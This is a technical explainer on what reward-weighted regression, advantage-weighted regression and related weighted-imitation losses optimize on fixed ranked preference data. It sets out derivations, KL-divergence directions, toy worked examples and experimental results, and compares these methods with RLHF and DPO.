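# What reward-weighted and advantage-weighted imitation optimize on fixed ranked data, compared with DPO

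## Ranked data, rewards and the two directions of KL divergence

After a large language model learns to predict text, developers train it further to make its answers more helpful and less harmful. Much of this later training uses rankings, made by people or another model, of several answers to the same prompt. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model to the rankings so that it can give any answer a quality score. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started.

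Training a model to imitate existing ranked answers, with larger weights on the better ones, takes less compute than RLHF because it requires no newly generated answers. In code, this is ordinary supervised training with one weight added per example. The usual formulas for the weight come from reward-weighted regression (RWR) and advantage-weighted regression (AWR), two methods from robot control. Does this training produce the same model that RLHF would?

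Researchers disagree about whether weighted imitation is enough. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is, provided the weights come from the exact solution of the RLHF problem. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that pure imitation tends to do worse than methods that also lower the probability of bad responses, as direct preference optimization (DPO) does, or that train on the model's own fresh samples. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes the data over the loss, finding that DPO's performance depends largely on the quality of the preferred answers and much less on that of the rejected ones.

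### Policies and ranked data

In reinforcement learning, a policy π(y|x) is a model seen as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x, where each response is a whole answer, not a single word. The reference policy π_ref is the model before alignment training, usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good answers, all weighted equally. Ranked data consist of prompts, each with two or more responses ordered from best to worst, collected once and not extended.

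The data distribution μ is the distribution that produced the responses in such a dataset. Many derivations take μ to be π_ref, but in practice the two often differ because developers reuse public datasets whose answers other models wrote. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, reduces the difference by first fine-tuning the model on the preferred answers. This brings π_ref closer to μ without making them equal. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats μ as separate from π_ref from the start, and uses "offline" to mean only that the model in training did not generate the data interactively.

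In a toy example, one prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 4. The most likely response therefore has the lowest reward, and the one with the highest reward appears about once in a hundred samples.

### From rankings to rewards

A ranking is an order, and RLHF needs numbers. The usual bridge for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x,y) and that people choose between two responses with probability

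P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. In the toy case people prefer B to A with probability σ(1), about 73%, and D to A with probability σ(4), about 98%. Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, that is, they look for the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable.

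For longer lists there is the Plackett-Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all K responses, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with probability proportional to exp(r). The probability of a whole ranking is the product over these steps,

P(y₁, y₂, …, y_K in that order | x) = ∏ₖ exp(r(x,yₖ)) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(r(x,yⱼ)).

The correct order D, C, B, A then has probability 0.83 × 0.67 × 0.73, or about 40%, so raters who follow the model perfectly would still produce some other order about 60% of the time. With two responses the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

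In both models, adding a number f(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x doesn't change the predicted choices, because the factor exp(f(x)) appears in the numerator and denominator of each fraction and cancels. For example, rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 4 predict the same choices as 10, 11, 12 and 14. Since f(x) can differ between prompts, we can't tell from rankings whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another. In principle, we can tell the size of the reward gaps between answers to the same prompt, because doubling every gap would predict that people agree more often than they do.

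Real data may not determine those gaps well. If D beats A every time the pair appears, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, and Tang and colleagues note that the logistic loss then pushes the gap towards infinity. A single ranking of four answers is consistent with any four rewards in the same order, so the size of a gap has to come from disagreement among raters or from what the reward model carries over from similar prompts. There may also be no reward that fits the preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of numbers can reproduce all three.

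The free constant f(x) does not affect the ranking models, but it does affect some training losses. If a loss weights each response by exp(r(x,y)/β), with β positive, adding f(x) to the reward multiplies all the weights on that prompt by exp(f(x)/β). At β = 1, a shift of 3 makes the prompt count about twenty times as much, even though no human judgement has changed. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that such a factor does not change the preferred mixture of answers within a prompt, only how much training emphasizes that prompt relative to others. That emphasis affects what a model with limited capacity learns.

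### The RLHF objective and its solution

The penalty in RLHF is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric, which will matter shortly. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes, on average over prompts,

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

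where the responses in the first term come from π itself. The temperature β acts as a price. It sets how much extra reward a policy must earn to justify each unit of divergence from the reference.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in full and credit to earlier work, the RWR and AWR papers among it. Fix one prompt and write the objective as a single average over responses from π:

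Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Divide by −β, so that maximizing becomes minimizing, and move the reward inside the logarithm as exp(r/β). The quantity to minimize is now

Σ_y π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)) ].

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the expression under π does not add up to one over all responses. Its sum is the normalizer, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). Dividing by it gives a proper distribution, the target policy

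π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

and the quantity to minimize becomes KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the best that any policy can do is bring the divergence to zero, and only π = π* does that.

In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes π* as the reference policy tilted towards reward. The arithmetic for the four responses at β = 1 is as follows.

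| Response | π_ref | Reward r | exp(r) | π_ref·exp(r) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.09 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.01 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.546 | 0.21 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | | Z ≈ 2.63 | 1.00 |

D rises from 1% to 21%. The average reward rises from 0.52 to 1.65, and subtracting the divergence of 0.68 leaves an objective of 0.97. A policy that always answered D would have a reward of 4 and a divergence of log 100, or 4.61, so it would score −0.61, below the untrained reference's 0.52. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would put all its probability on D. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They argue that it would be undesirable even with a perfect reward, because a language model should produce a range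 of answers. They interpret π_ref as a prior belief, exp(r/β) as evidence, and π* as the posterior.

The free constant in the reward does not affect π*. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), which cancels, so rankings determine everything about π* that the reward can influence. If π_ref gives a response probability zero, π* does too, however good the response is.

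More surprising, perhaps, is that the target can favour an answer that people like less. Taking the ratio of two responses under π* removes Z(x) and leaves

log[π*(D)/π*(A)] = log[π_ref(D)/π_ref(A)] + (r(D) − r(A))/β.

The first term is log(0.01/0.60), or −4.09, and the second is 4. A therefore stays slightly ahead of D, at 23% against 21%, although 98 raters in 100 would choose D. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the general condition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. The better response gets the higher probability only if its reward advantage divided by β exceeds the other response's log-probability advantage under the reference. They do not count this outcome as a failure of RLHF, whose objective trades reward against staying close to the reference. But a policy can optimize that objective and still disagree with the raters. Lowering the temperature to β = 0.5 removes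 the disagreement here, because the target then gives D 79% and A less than 2%.

Lambert reports that some 2026 recipes for tool-using models, including GLM-5 and the Kimi K2 and K3 series, leave the KL penalty to a reference out of this objective. Many of these recipes get their rewards from checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, and Lambert considers such checks much harder to exploit than a reward model. The penalty is easier to justify when rewards are learned from rankings, and π* remains the natural standard for comparing the losses.

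### Forward and reverse KL

The derivation introduces a second KL divergence that is easy to confuse with the first. KL(π‖π_ref) is the penalty inside the objective and measures how far the policy is from the reference policy, where it started, while KL(π‖π*) measures how far it is from the optimal policy π*. The whole objective, including the reward, equals β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*). The distance from π* can also be measured in the other direction, as KL(π*‖π).

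Reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), averages over responses sampled from the policy. It increases when the policy puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under the target. An answer with zero probability under the policy contributes nothing to the sum, so dropping an answer raises the divergence only through the probability that shifts to the other answers. Forward KL, KL(π*‖π), averages over responses sampled from the target. It is large when the policy gives these responses too little probability, and infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response that has nonzero probability under the target.

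Suppose a trained policy gives D a probability of only 0.1% and divides the rest among A, B and C in the target's proportions. Its forward KL is 0.93 and its reverse KL is 0.23. Now suppose instead that there is a fifth response, a string of gibberish with probability 0.0001 under the target, and that the policy produces it 10% of the time while keeping the other four in the target's proportions. The forward KL is about 0.10 and the reverse KL about 0.60. As the gibberish's probability under the target falls toward zero, the reverse KL grows without limit, while the forward KL stays at about 0.10.

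Imitation minimizes the forward KL divergence. For any distribution p and policy π, this divergence is Σ p log p − Σ p log π. The first sum does not involve the policy, so minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing the average log-likelihood of samples from p, which is what supervised training does. RLHF with its KL penalty minimizes reverse KL, since the samples come from the policy. This difference causes much of the disagreement over weighted imitation. A dataset of decent answers contains no gibberish, so a loss that only raises the likelihood of those answers does not directly penalize a policy for also producing gibberish.

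The literature usually calls forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", a mode being a peak of the distribution. Tajwar and colleagues use this distinction to argue that a mode-seeking objective can quickly concentrate probability on some of the good responses, while imitation pushes up all of them at once and moves probability slowly. The labels need care, though, because *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) showed that the direction of the penalty mainly changes the target of training. How many good answers keep substantial probability depends more on the strength of the penalty and on the size of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities. The toy case is consistent with this, since at β = 0.5 the target itself puts nearly four-fifths of its probability on D, and a policy that fits it perfectly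 will be narrow whichever divergence is used to fit it.

If a policy is flexible enough to match π* exactly, both directions of KL have the same optimum, because each is zero only at π*. Tajwar and colleagues accept that the methods they compare share one optimum in theory, given full coverage of the possible responses and unlimited computation. When these conditions don't hold, a good forward fit does not guarantee a good RLHF score. The RLHF objective falls short of its maximum by exactly β times the reverse KL, and Shu and colleagues show that a small forward KL keeps the reverse KL small only when the policy is already close to the target everywhere. Even so, Korbak and colleagues cite a fine-tuning method that minimizes forward KL to a target of this kind and gets results comparable with RLHF's.

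All of this assumes that weighted imitation targets π*, but copying better answers more strongly doesn't ensure that. Shu and colleagues prove that a weighted likelihood is a forward-KL fit to the distribution proportional to μ(y|x) times the weight, so the target depends on the data and weights. In their example, two responses are equally likely under the reference and have rewards 1 and 0. At β = 1, the RLHF target gives the better response a probability of 73%. If the raw reward is used as the weight, the worse response gets weight zero, so imitation drives the better one's probability to 100%, and more data only brings the model closer to that wrong target.

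## How reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression are derived

Maximizing a weighted likelihood fits the model to the data distribution multiplied by the weight, so the weight determines what the model learns. The usual weight, exp(r/β), can be derived in two ways. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) comes from treating reward as a kind of probability, and advantage-weighted regression (AWR) comes from maximizing reward while limiting how far the policy can move from the data.

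In robot control, a policy chooses actions, such as the forces in an arm's joints, based on the robot's current state. For a language model, the state is the prompt x and the action is the whole response y. Each episode then ends after one action, so some of the approximations in the robotics papers are unnecessary.

### Reward as an unnormalized probability

Expectation-maximization (EM) is a standard method for fitting a statistical model when some of the data is hidden. It alternates between estimating the hidden data with the current model and refitting the model to the completed data. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a reinforcement learning procedure from 1989 has the same structure. They used this to derive conditions under which every update raises the average reward, even if the parameters change a great deal. Gradient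 ascent is guaranteed to raise it only when the steps are small.

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, generalized the idea and derived RWR from it. Suppose that every response has a positive score u(x,y), which is either the reward itself or an increasing function of it. The product π(y|x)·u(x,y) then behaves like a probability distribution over responses, except that it adds up to the expected score,

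J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x)·u(x,y),

and not to one. To maximize J, take its logarithm and bring in an arbitrary distribution q over the same responses:

log J(π) = log Σ_y q(y)·[π(y|x)·u(x,y)/q(y)] ≥ Σ_y q(y)·log[π(y|x)·u(x,y)/q(y)].

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The policy appears on the right-hand side only in the term Σ q(y) log π(y|x), which is a weighted log-likelihood.

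Each round of RWR has two steps. The expectation step holds the policy at its current version π_k and picks the q that makes the bound as high as possible. That is q(y) = π_k(y|x)·u(x,y)/J(π_k), because every ratio inside the sum then equals J(π_k) and the bound touches log J(π_k). The maximization step holds this q and improves the policy. Since q is the current policy times the score, up to a constant, the new policy is

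π_{k+1} = argmax over π of E[u(x,y)·log π(y|x)], with y sampled from π_k.

The maximization step imitates the model's own samples, each weighted by its score. It cannot reduce the expected score J, because the lower bound on log J equals log J(π_k) before the step, and the step can only raise that bound.

Robot policies often add Gaussian noise to a predicted action. For these policies, maximizing the weighted likelihood is the same as weighted least-squares regression, which gave the method its name. In simulation, Peters and Schaal trained an arm with three joints in about two hours of robot time, and its commands were almost identical to the calculated optimal ones. An arm with seven joints took about six hours and ended further from the optimum.

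### Linear and exponential weights

The derivation works for any positive score. If rewards have a known lower limit, adding a constant is the simplest way to make them positive. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) derives the exact update for weights that are linear in the reward. Each action's new probability is its old probability times its expected return, divided by the average return. For a single prompt, the average score therefore rises by the variance of the scores divided by their mean.

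In the toy example, where A, B, C and D have rewards 0, 1, 2 and 4, adding 1 makes all four scores positive. One round of linear weighting then changes their probabilities from 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% to about 39%, 39%, 18% and 3%, and the average reward rises by 0.36. If we add 10 instead, the average rises by only 0.05. If we add nothing, A gets weight zero and its probability falls to zero. Rankings don't determine which constant to add, so the result of linear weighting depends on an arbitrary choice. Exponential weights avoid this problem within a prompt because the constant cancels.

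Peters and Schaal used exponential weights for a different reason, which was that their rewards had no lower limit. Their score is τ·exp(−τc), where c is a positive cost (the negative of the reward) and τ is the inverse of the temperature. In every round, they set the temperature to the weighted average cost, so the weights become more selective as the policy improves. On a one-dimensional example, this temperature update made learning about four times as fast and helped to avoid local optima.

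They required the score to be strictly monotonic in the reward and expected the best policy to stay the same. Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample. One action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 2/3. If the weight is 3 to the power of the reward, the first action has an average weight of 3 and the second an average of (9 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 3.67. Training therefore moves towards the worse action, because exponentiating individual rewards gives extra weight to variance as well as quality.

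The counterexample applies only when the reward for an action varies. A reward model gives each response a single fixed score, so applying an increasing function to the scores cannot change which response is best. But if the weights come directly from individual human scores, exponentiating those scores favours responses that raters disagree about.

### Limiting the distance from the data

EM explains why reward-weighted imitation improves a policy, but it uses the exponential only as a convenient way to make rewards positive. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) derives the exponential by maximizing expected reward under a limit ε on the KL divergence from the data. Without that limit, a policy that maximizes observed reward tends to rely too heavily on lucky samples and to abandon actions that have only been tried badly.

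For a single prompt, the problem is to maximize Σ π(y|x)·r(x,y) subject to KL(π‖μ) ≤ ε. The solution is proportional to μ(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), and the temperature β is the one that minimizes

β·ε + β·log Σ_y μ(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β).

The user sets a limit on how far the policy may move, and that limit determines the temperature β. In the toy example with μ = π_ref, a limit of 0.68 gives β = 1, and a limit of 3.37 gives β = 0.5. When an action also changes the next state, the exponent includes the estimated change in future reward.

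The method still depended on its starting data. Peters and colleagues used it in a simulated table tennis task to learn which of many strokes to play. When the initial policy succeeded about 24% of the time, the method could stop improving early, at about 39%, while better starting policies led to success rates of up to 59%.

In 2018, Wang, Xiong and colleagues applied the same weights to fixed data in *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data*. Their method, monotonic advantage re-weighted imitation learning (MARWIL), weights each recorded action by exp(A/β), where A is the action's advantage. It does not require the probabilities with which the earlier policy chose its actions. They proved that the distribution MARWIL imitates is at least as good as the earlier policy in every state. The guarantee is weaker for a network that fits this distribution imperfectly.

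In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, unweighted imitation of recorded driving earned 2,710 points per episode. MARWIL earned 5,583 at β = 4 and 9,492 at β = 1. Wang and colleagues also tried weights of 1 + A/β, which become negative for sufficiently bad actions and so make the policy less likely to take them. Those weights earned 6,396 at β = 4 and 7,152 at β = 1. Discouraging bad actions therefore helped at β = 4, where the exponential weights are mild, but the sharper exponential weights at β = 1 did better without it.

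### The derivation of AWR

AWR combines the constraint with an advantage. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, begin with the expected improvement of a new policy over the policy μ that produced the data, J(π) − J(μ), where J now stands for expected reward. Let V(x) be the average reward of μ's responses to the prompt, so that the advantage is A(x,y) = r(x,y) − V(x). The improvement is then the average advantage of the new policy's responses,

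J(π) − J(μ) = E[Σ_y π(y|x)·A(x,y)], averaged over prompts.

For a robot, this average should cover the states that the new policy would visit, which we can't determine from the data. Peng and colleagues instead use the states that μ visited, which is a good approximation while the two policies are close. Prompts require no approximation, because the model's answer does not affect which prompt it gets.

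The new policy must also satisfy KL(π‖μ) ≤ ε on average over prompts. To solve the constrained problem, fix one prompt and write the Lagrangian, which adds a term for each constraint to the objective:

L = Σ_y π(y|x)·A(x,y) + β·[ε − Σ_y π(y|x)·log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x))] + α·[1 − Σ_y π(y|x)].

Here β is the price of moving away from the data, and α keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

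A(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) − β − α = 0.

Solving for the policy, and collecting everything that does not depend on y into a normalizer, gives

π*_μ(y|x) = μ(y|x)·exp(A(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

This has the same form as the RLHF target π*, except that it tilts the data distribution μ towards reward, while RLHF tilts the reference policy π_ref. The two targets coincide only if μ = π_ref. Using the advantage instead of the reward doesn't change the target, because V(x) cancels like any other constant added to a prompt's rewards.

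A neural network cannot simply adopt this formula, since sampling from it would require scores for every possible response. Peng and colleagues instead look for the network that minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(π*_μ‖π), averaged over prompts. Leaving out the part that does not involve the network, this means maximizing

E[(1/Z(x))·Σ_y μ(y|x)·exp(A(x,y)/β)·log π(y|x)].

The sum over μ is an average over the dataset, so every term except 1/Z(x) is easy to compute. AWR drops that factor and maximizes

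E[exp(A(x,y)/β)·log π(y|x)], averaged over the dataset.

AWR first solves the policy problem analytically under a reverse-KL constraint, which gives the solution π*_μ its exponential form. It then fits the network to π*_μ by minimizing forward KL, which gives a loss that needs only recorded data. Because the two steps use different directions of KL, the fitted policy may not be the network's best solution to the original problem unless the network can match π*_μ exactly.

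Dropping 1/Z(x) leaves the best response distribution for each prompt unchanged but alters how much each prompt counts. Peng and colleagues write the maximization problems with and without the factor as equal, while Wang and colleagues say that dropping it changes the weighting. The EM derivation drops no such factor. Its loss comes from a bound on the log of the expected score over all prompts together, so prompts with higher scores should count for more. The loss is therefore exact for the EM objective but approximate for the objective whose derivation drops 1/Z(x).

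### AWR as an algorithm

Peng and colleagues designed AWR for a robot that keeps collecting data. Each iteration has three steps:

1. The current policy acts for about 2,000 time steps, and the algorithm adds the results to a buffer that holds the latest 50,000.
2. A value network learns to predict the average return V from each state in the buffer, by ordinary regression.
3. The policy network imitates the actions in the buffer with weights exp(A/β).

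The buffer holds actions from many earlier policies, so μ is a mixture of those policies, and V estimates the average return across all of them. The return that follows an action is a single noisy sample. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that putting this sample in the exponent biases the weights, but they found that the method worked well anyway. The bias arises for the same reason that the gamble beat the safe action in Štrupl and colleagues' example.

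Subtracting the baseline V(x) does not change the ideal policy for any one prompt, but it removes the arbitrary level of each prompt's rewards, which would otherwise affect how much the prompt counts. Z(x) can then differ between prompts only because of how widely their rewards are spread around the average.

In principle β depends on the limit ε, and earlier methods updated it during training. Peng and colleagues found that a constant β worked well and set it to 0.05 in every experiment. They also capped the weights at 20, because a few very large weights could make the gradients explode.

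Capping the weights changes the target and makes it depend on the baseline, even within one prompt. In the toy case at β = 1, the average reward under π_ref is 0.52, so D has an advantage of 3.48 and a weight of about 32. Capping that weight at 20 lowers D's share of the target from 21% to 14%. Without the baseline, D's weight would be 55, and the same cap would lower its share to 9%.

At β = 0.05, the weight is capped for every advantage above 0.15, while an advantage of −0.15 gets a weight of only 0.05. If most advantages are above 0.15 or below −0.15, AWR comes close to imitating all above-average actions equally and ignoring the rest. The same β can therefore give smooth weighting on one reward scale and filtering on another. Wang and colleagues partly avoid this dependence on scale by dividing advantages by their typical size.

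### What AWR's experiments found

Peng and colleagues compared AWR with RWR and several other algorithms on standard simulated control tasks. The table shows average final returns over five runs, including those of soft actor-critic (SAC), a strong method that learns the value of individual actions.

| Task | RWR | AWR | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 181 | 5,067 | 5,909 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,400 | 9,136 | 9,297 |
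| Hopper | 605 | 3,405 | 2,769 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 4,996 | 8,048 |
| Walker2d | 406 | 5,813 | 5,805 |
| LunarLander | 185 | 229 | not tested |

AWR beat RWR on all six tasks, by a factor of five or more on five of them. It roughly matched SAC's final performance on most tasks but needed more data to do so, and it fell far behind SAC on Humanoid.

The two regression methods differ in several ways, so Peng and colleagues also removed AWR's components one at a time. Removing the buffer of old data or the baseline hurt performance most. Training only on the latest policy's data made learning unstable, perhaps because the network overfitted the smaller sample. Replacing the smoothed estimates of return with raw ones hurt performance less. They also varied the buffer's size from 5,000 to 500,000 time steps. Small buffers made learning unstable, while large ones made it steadier but slower, since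 μ changes slowly when most of the data are old and the KL constraint keeps the policy close to μ.

Removing the baseline clearly hurt performance, even though the baseline cancels in the exact solution. The cap on the weights may explain part of this. If the version without a baseline kept the same settings, any return above 0.15 received the maximum weight, so training was close to unweighted imitation wherever returns were positive.

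The experiments on static datasets most closely resemble training on ranked responses. For each task, Peng and colleagues recorded a million time steps from a policy trained with SAC, then ran AWR on that data without collecting more. AWR matched or exceeded the policy that had produced the data, and performed about as well as BCQ and BEAR, which are more complicated algorithms designed for fixed data. Plain imitation also often beat standard reinforcement learning algorithms on these datasets, so good demonstrations probably account for some of AWR's success.

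Other methods for fixed data keep AWR's policy step but estimate the advantage differently. Advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC), critic regularized regression (CRR) and implicit Q-learning all train a Q-function, a network that predicts the return of an action in a given state. They then imitate the recorded actions, weighting each one based on the Q-function's predictions.

In *Q-Value Weighted Regression*, Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) gave one reason to want such a network. They proved that AWR merely clones the data if each state occurs with only one action, because the weights are positive and a single action ends up with probability one whatever its weight. They also built a game in which the player has five moves to switch bits from 0 to 1. AWR's performance began to decline with eight bits, and with 20 to 30 it struggled to switch even one. Their method, which samples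 several actions per state and scores them with a Q-function, still did well with 30 bits.

Ranked data avoid the extreme case because each prompt has at least two responses. If a dataset keeps only the winner of each pair, however, the extreme case returns, and the weights can only change how much each prompt counts. Sampling extra responses and scoring them with a reward model would correspond to Kozakowski and colleagues' solution, but it would require generating new text.

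### Repeated rounds on fresh samples

RWR's original form repeats its update, each time with new samples from the latest policy. Assume that the model fits its target exactly in every round. The first round gives π_1 ∝ π_0·exp(r/β). The second multiplies this by exp(r/β) again, and after k rounds

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x)·exp(k·r(x,y)/β).

Repeating the update k times is therefore the same as dividing the temperature by k. The toy case changes as follows under repeated updates, starting from the reference policy at β = 1.

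| Rounds | Equivalent β | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 23% | 31% | 25% | 21% | 1.65 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2% | 6% | 13% | 79% | 3.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2% | 97% | 3.94 |

The limit is a greedy policy, which always gives the best response. If several responses tie for best, they keep their original proportions.

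Each round keeps the policy close to the previous round's policy, but not necessarily to the original reference. The RLHF objective at β = 1 rises from 0.52 to 0.97 after one round. After two rounds it falls to 0.13 (an expected reward of 3.50 minus a divergence of 3.37), which is lower than before training. A second round therefore helps only if the goal was a lower temperature.

Štrupl and colleagues proved that repeated RWR converges to the highest possible expected return, which had been an open question for this family of methods. Earlier results showed only that the return never falls, which doesn't rule out getting stuck at a poor policy. The proof requires weights that are linear in strictly positive returns, exact knowledge of the expected returns, and a policy that can represent every update without error. The initial policy must also give every action some probability. When the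 numbers of states and actions are finite, the remaining error shrinks at least geometrically, at a rate that depends on how close the second-best action is to the best. Convergence can be slower in continuous problems.

With linear weights and 1 added to the toy rewards, D passes 50% in the sixth round. If we add 10 instead, D passes 50% in the 19th round. Štrupl and colleagues also note that shifting rewards upwards can slow convergence. They tested the exact update in a small grid world with four rooms, and it converged smoothly. Their theorem does not cover neural networks.

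Sampling weakens the result further. If 100 responses to the toy prompt include no D, which happens about 37% of the time, an exact fit to that sample gives D a probability of zero, and no later round can raise it. A real network will usually leave D some probability, but the theorem doesn't determine how much.

The optimum in this theorem is the greedy policy, which is often undesirable for a generative model. In *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) derived the same rule for flow-matching models, which generate images by gradually transforming random noise. After N exact rounds, the model's distribution is the original one times the weight to the power N. If a single image has the highest reward, the distribution collapses onto it as N grows.

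Their experiments agreed with the derivation. When they rewarded a model of handwritten digits for producing even numbers, larger reward weights made its images less varied. With Stable Diffusion 3, a large text-to-image model, and a reward for matching the prompt, every method they tried without a penalty on distance from the original model produced high-scoring but nearly identical images. Adding the penalty prevented this collapse in their own method and two others. In the digit experiments, the penalty reduced the reward only slightly.

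In principle, the weights can anchor every round to π_ref. If round k weights each new sample by exp(r/β)·π_ref(y|x)/π_k(y|x), the current policy π_k cancels and every round has the same target, π*. Further rounds then correct errors in the fit without lowering the temperature.

### Repeated passes over a fixed dataset

This compounding does not happen when a model trains several times on the same data. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 responses in the reference policy's proportions: 600 copies of A, 300 of B, 90 of C and 10 of D. At β = 1, their total weights are about 600, 815, 665 and 546, so the best fit gives D a 21% probability. If the model then generated 1,000 new responses, about 208 would be D, and reweighting the new responses would raise D's share to 79%. But the fixed dataset still contains only 10 copies of D, so a second pass uses the same total weights and has the same optimum,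 where the average gradient is zero.

Training for more epochs can bring the network closer to the weighted data, or make it memorize them, but it does not lower the temperature. The same holds for AWR on a static dataset, because the baseline estimates the average reward of the recorded responses. That average does not change as the policy improves, so the weights do not change either, apart from estimation error. Fan and colleagues therefore treat training on fixed data as the first round of the online method.

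The difference comes from a step in Peters and Schaal's derivation. Their formula for q contains the current policy's probability of each action, and they replace that probability with the action's frequency in the sample. This is valid only if the sample came from the current policy. With fixed data sampled from μ, the correct weight in round k would be exp(r/β)·π_k(y|x)/μ(y|x), where the ratio corrects for sampling from μ instead of π_k. Peters and Schaal suggest importance sampling, a correction of this kind, for learning an initial policy offline.

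AWR leaves the ratio out, and Peng and colleagues point to the high variance of such corrections. With ranked data, μ(y|x) is also often unknown, because the responses came from people or from models whose probabilities nobody recorded. Halving the temperature and training once gives the effect of two rounds. In the dataset of 1,000 responses, the ten copies of D would then carry 79% of the total weight.

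## The case for weighted imitation in language models

If the responses come from the reference policy and their weights are exp(r/β), weighted imitation and RLHF have the same optimum, the target policy π*. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also treats imitation and RLHF as two ways to reach this policy. Supporters of weighted imitation therefore see little reason to use RLHF when they can aim for the same policy with a fixed dataset and a small change to the SFT loss.

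Du and colleagues also argue that negative weights can make training unstable. The weighted loss is the average of −w·log π(y|x), where w is a response's weight. Since log π is never positive, the loss can't fall below zero if every weight is non-negative. A negative weight removes this lower bound. With w = −1, each thousandfold cut in a response's probability lowers its loss term by another 6.9, however unlikely the response already is, so training can keep reducing the probability of one bad answer indefinitely.

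Du and colleagues state that the loss has a lower bound of zero, which a policy reaches by giving all its probability to the response with the largest weight. This can't be right if other responses also have positive weights, because the policy would give them zero probability and the loss on them would be infinite. The loss is lowest when the policy is proportional to μ·w, where it is about 3.6 in the toy example at β = 1. The loss is therefore still bounded below, and DPO's loss is never negative either, but minimizing DPO's loss can lower the log-probability of a rejected response without limit.

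*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes removing negative examples as a simple way to prevent collapse, but one that keeps the model closer to the data and so limits how far it can improve before it needs fresh samples.

Training is also simpler with weighted imitation than with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF. PPO needs the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic that predicts rewards, and it generates new responses throughout training. Weighted imitation can score the dataset once, before training starts.

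Finally, weights can reflect the size of a reward gap as well as its direction. In the toy example, D's reward is 4 higher than A's and B's is only 1 higher, but a single DPO pair records only which response won. Exponential weights at β = 1 make D count about 55 times as much as A, and B less than three times as much as A. This helps only if the reward model has estimated the gaps well.

### From a ranking to weights

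Suppose a dataset contains each of the four toy responses once, and A, B, C and D have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 4. The table shows how some common rules divide the training weight among them. A model that fits the weighted data exactly would give each response a probability equal to its share.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the top response | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Weights of 1 to 4 by rank | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
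| exp(r/β), β = 1 | 2% | 4% | 11% | 83% |
| exp(r/β), β = 5 | 17% | 21% | 25% | 37% |
| Positive advantage over the dataset's average (1.75) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Positive advantage over the reference policy's average (0.52) | 0% | 9% | 27% | 64% |

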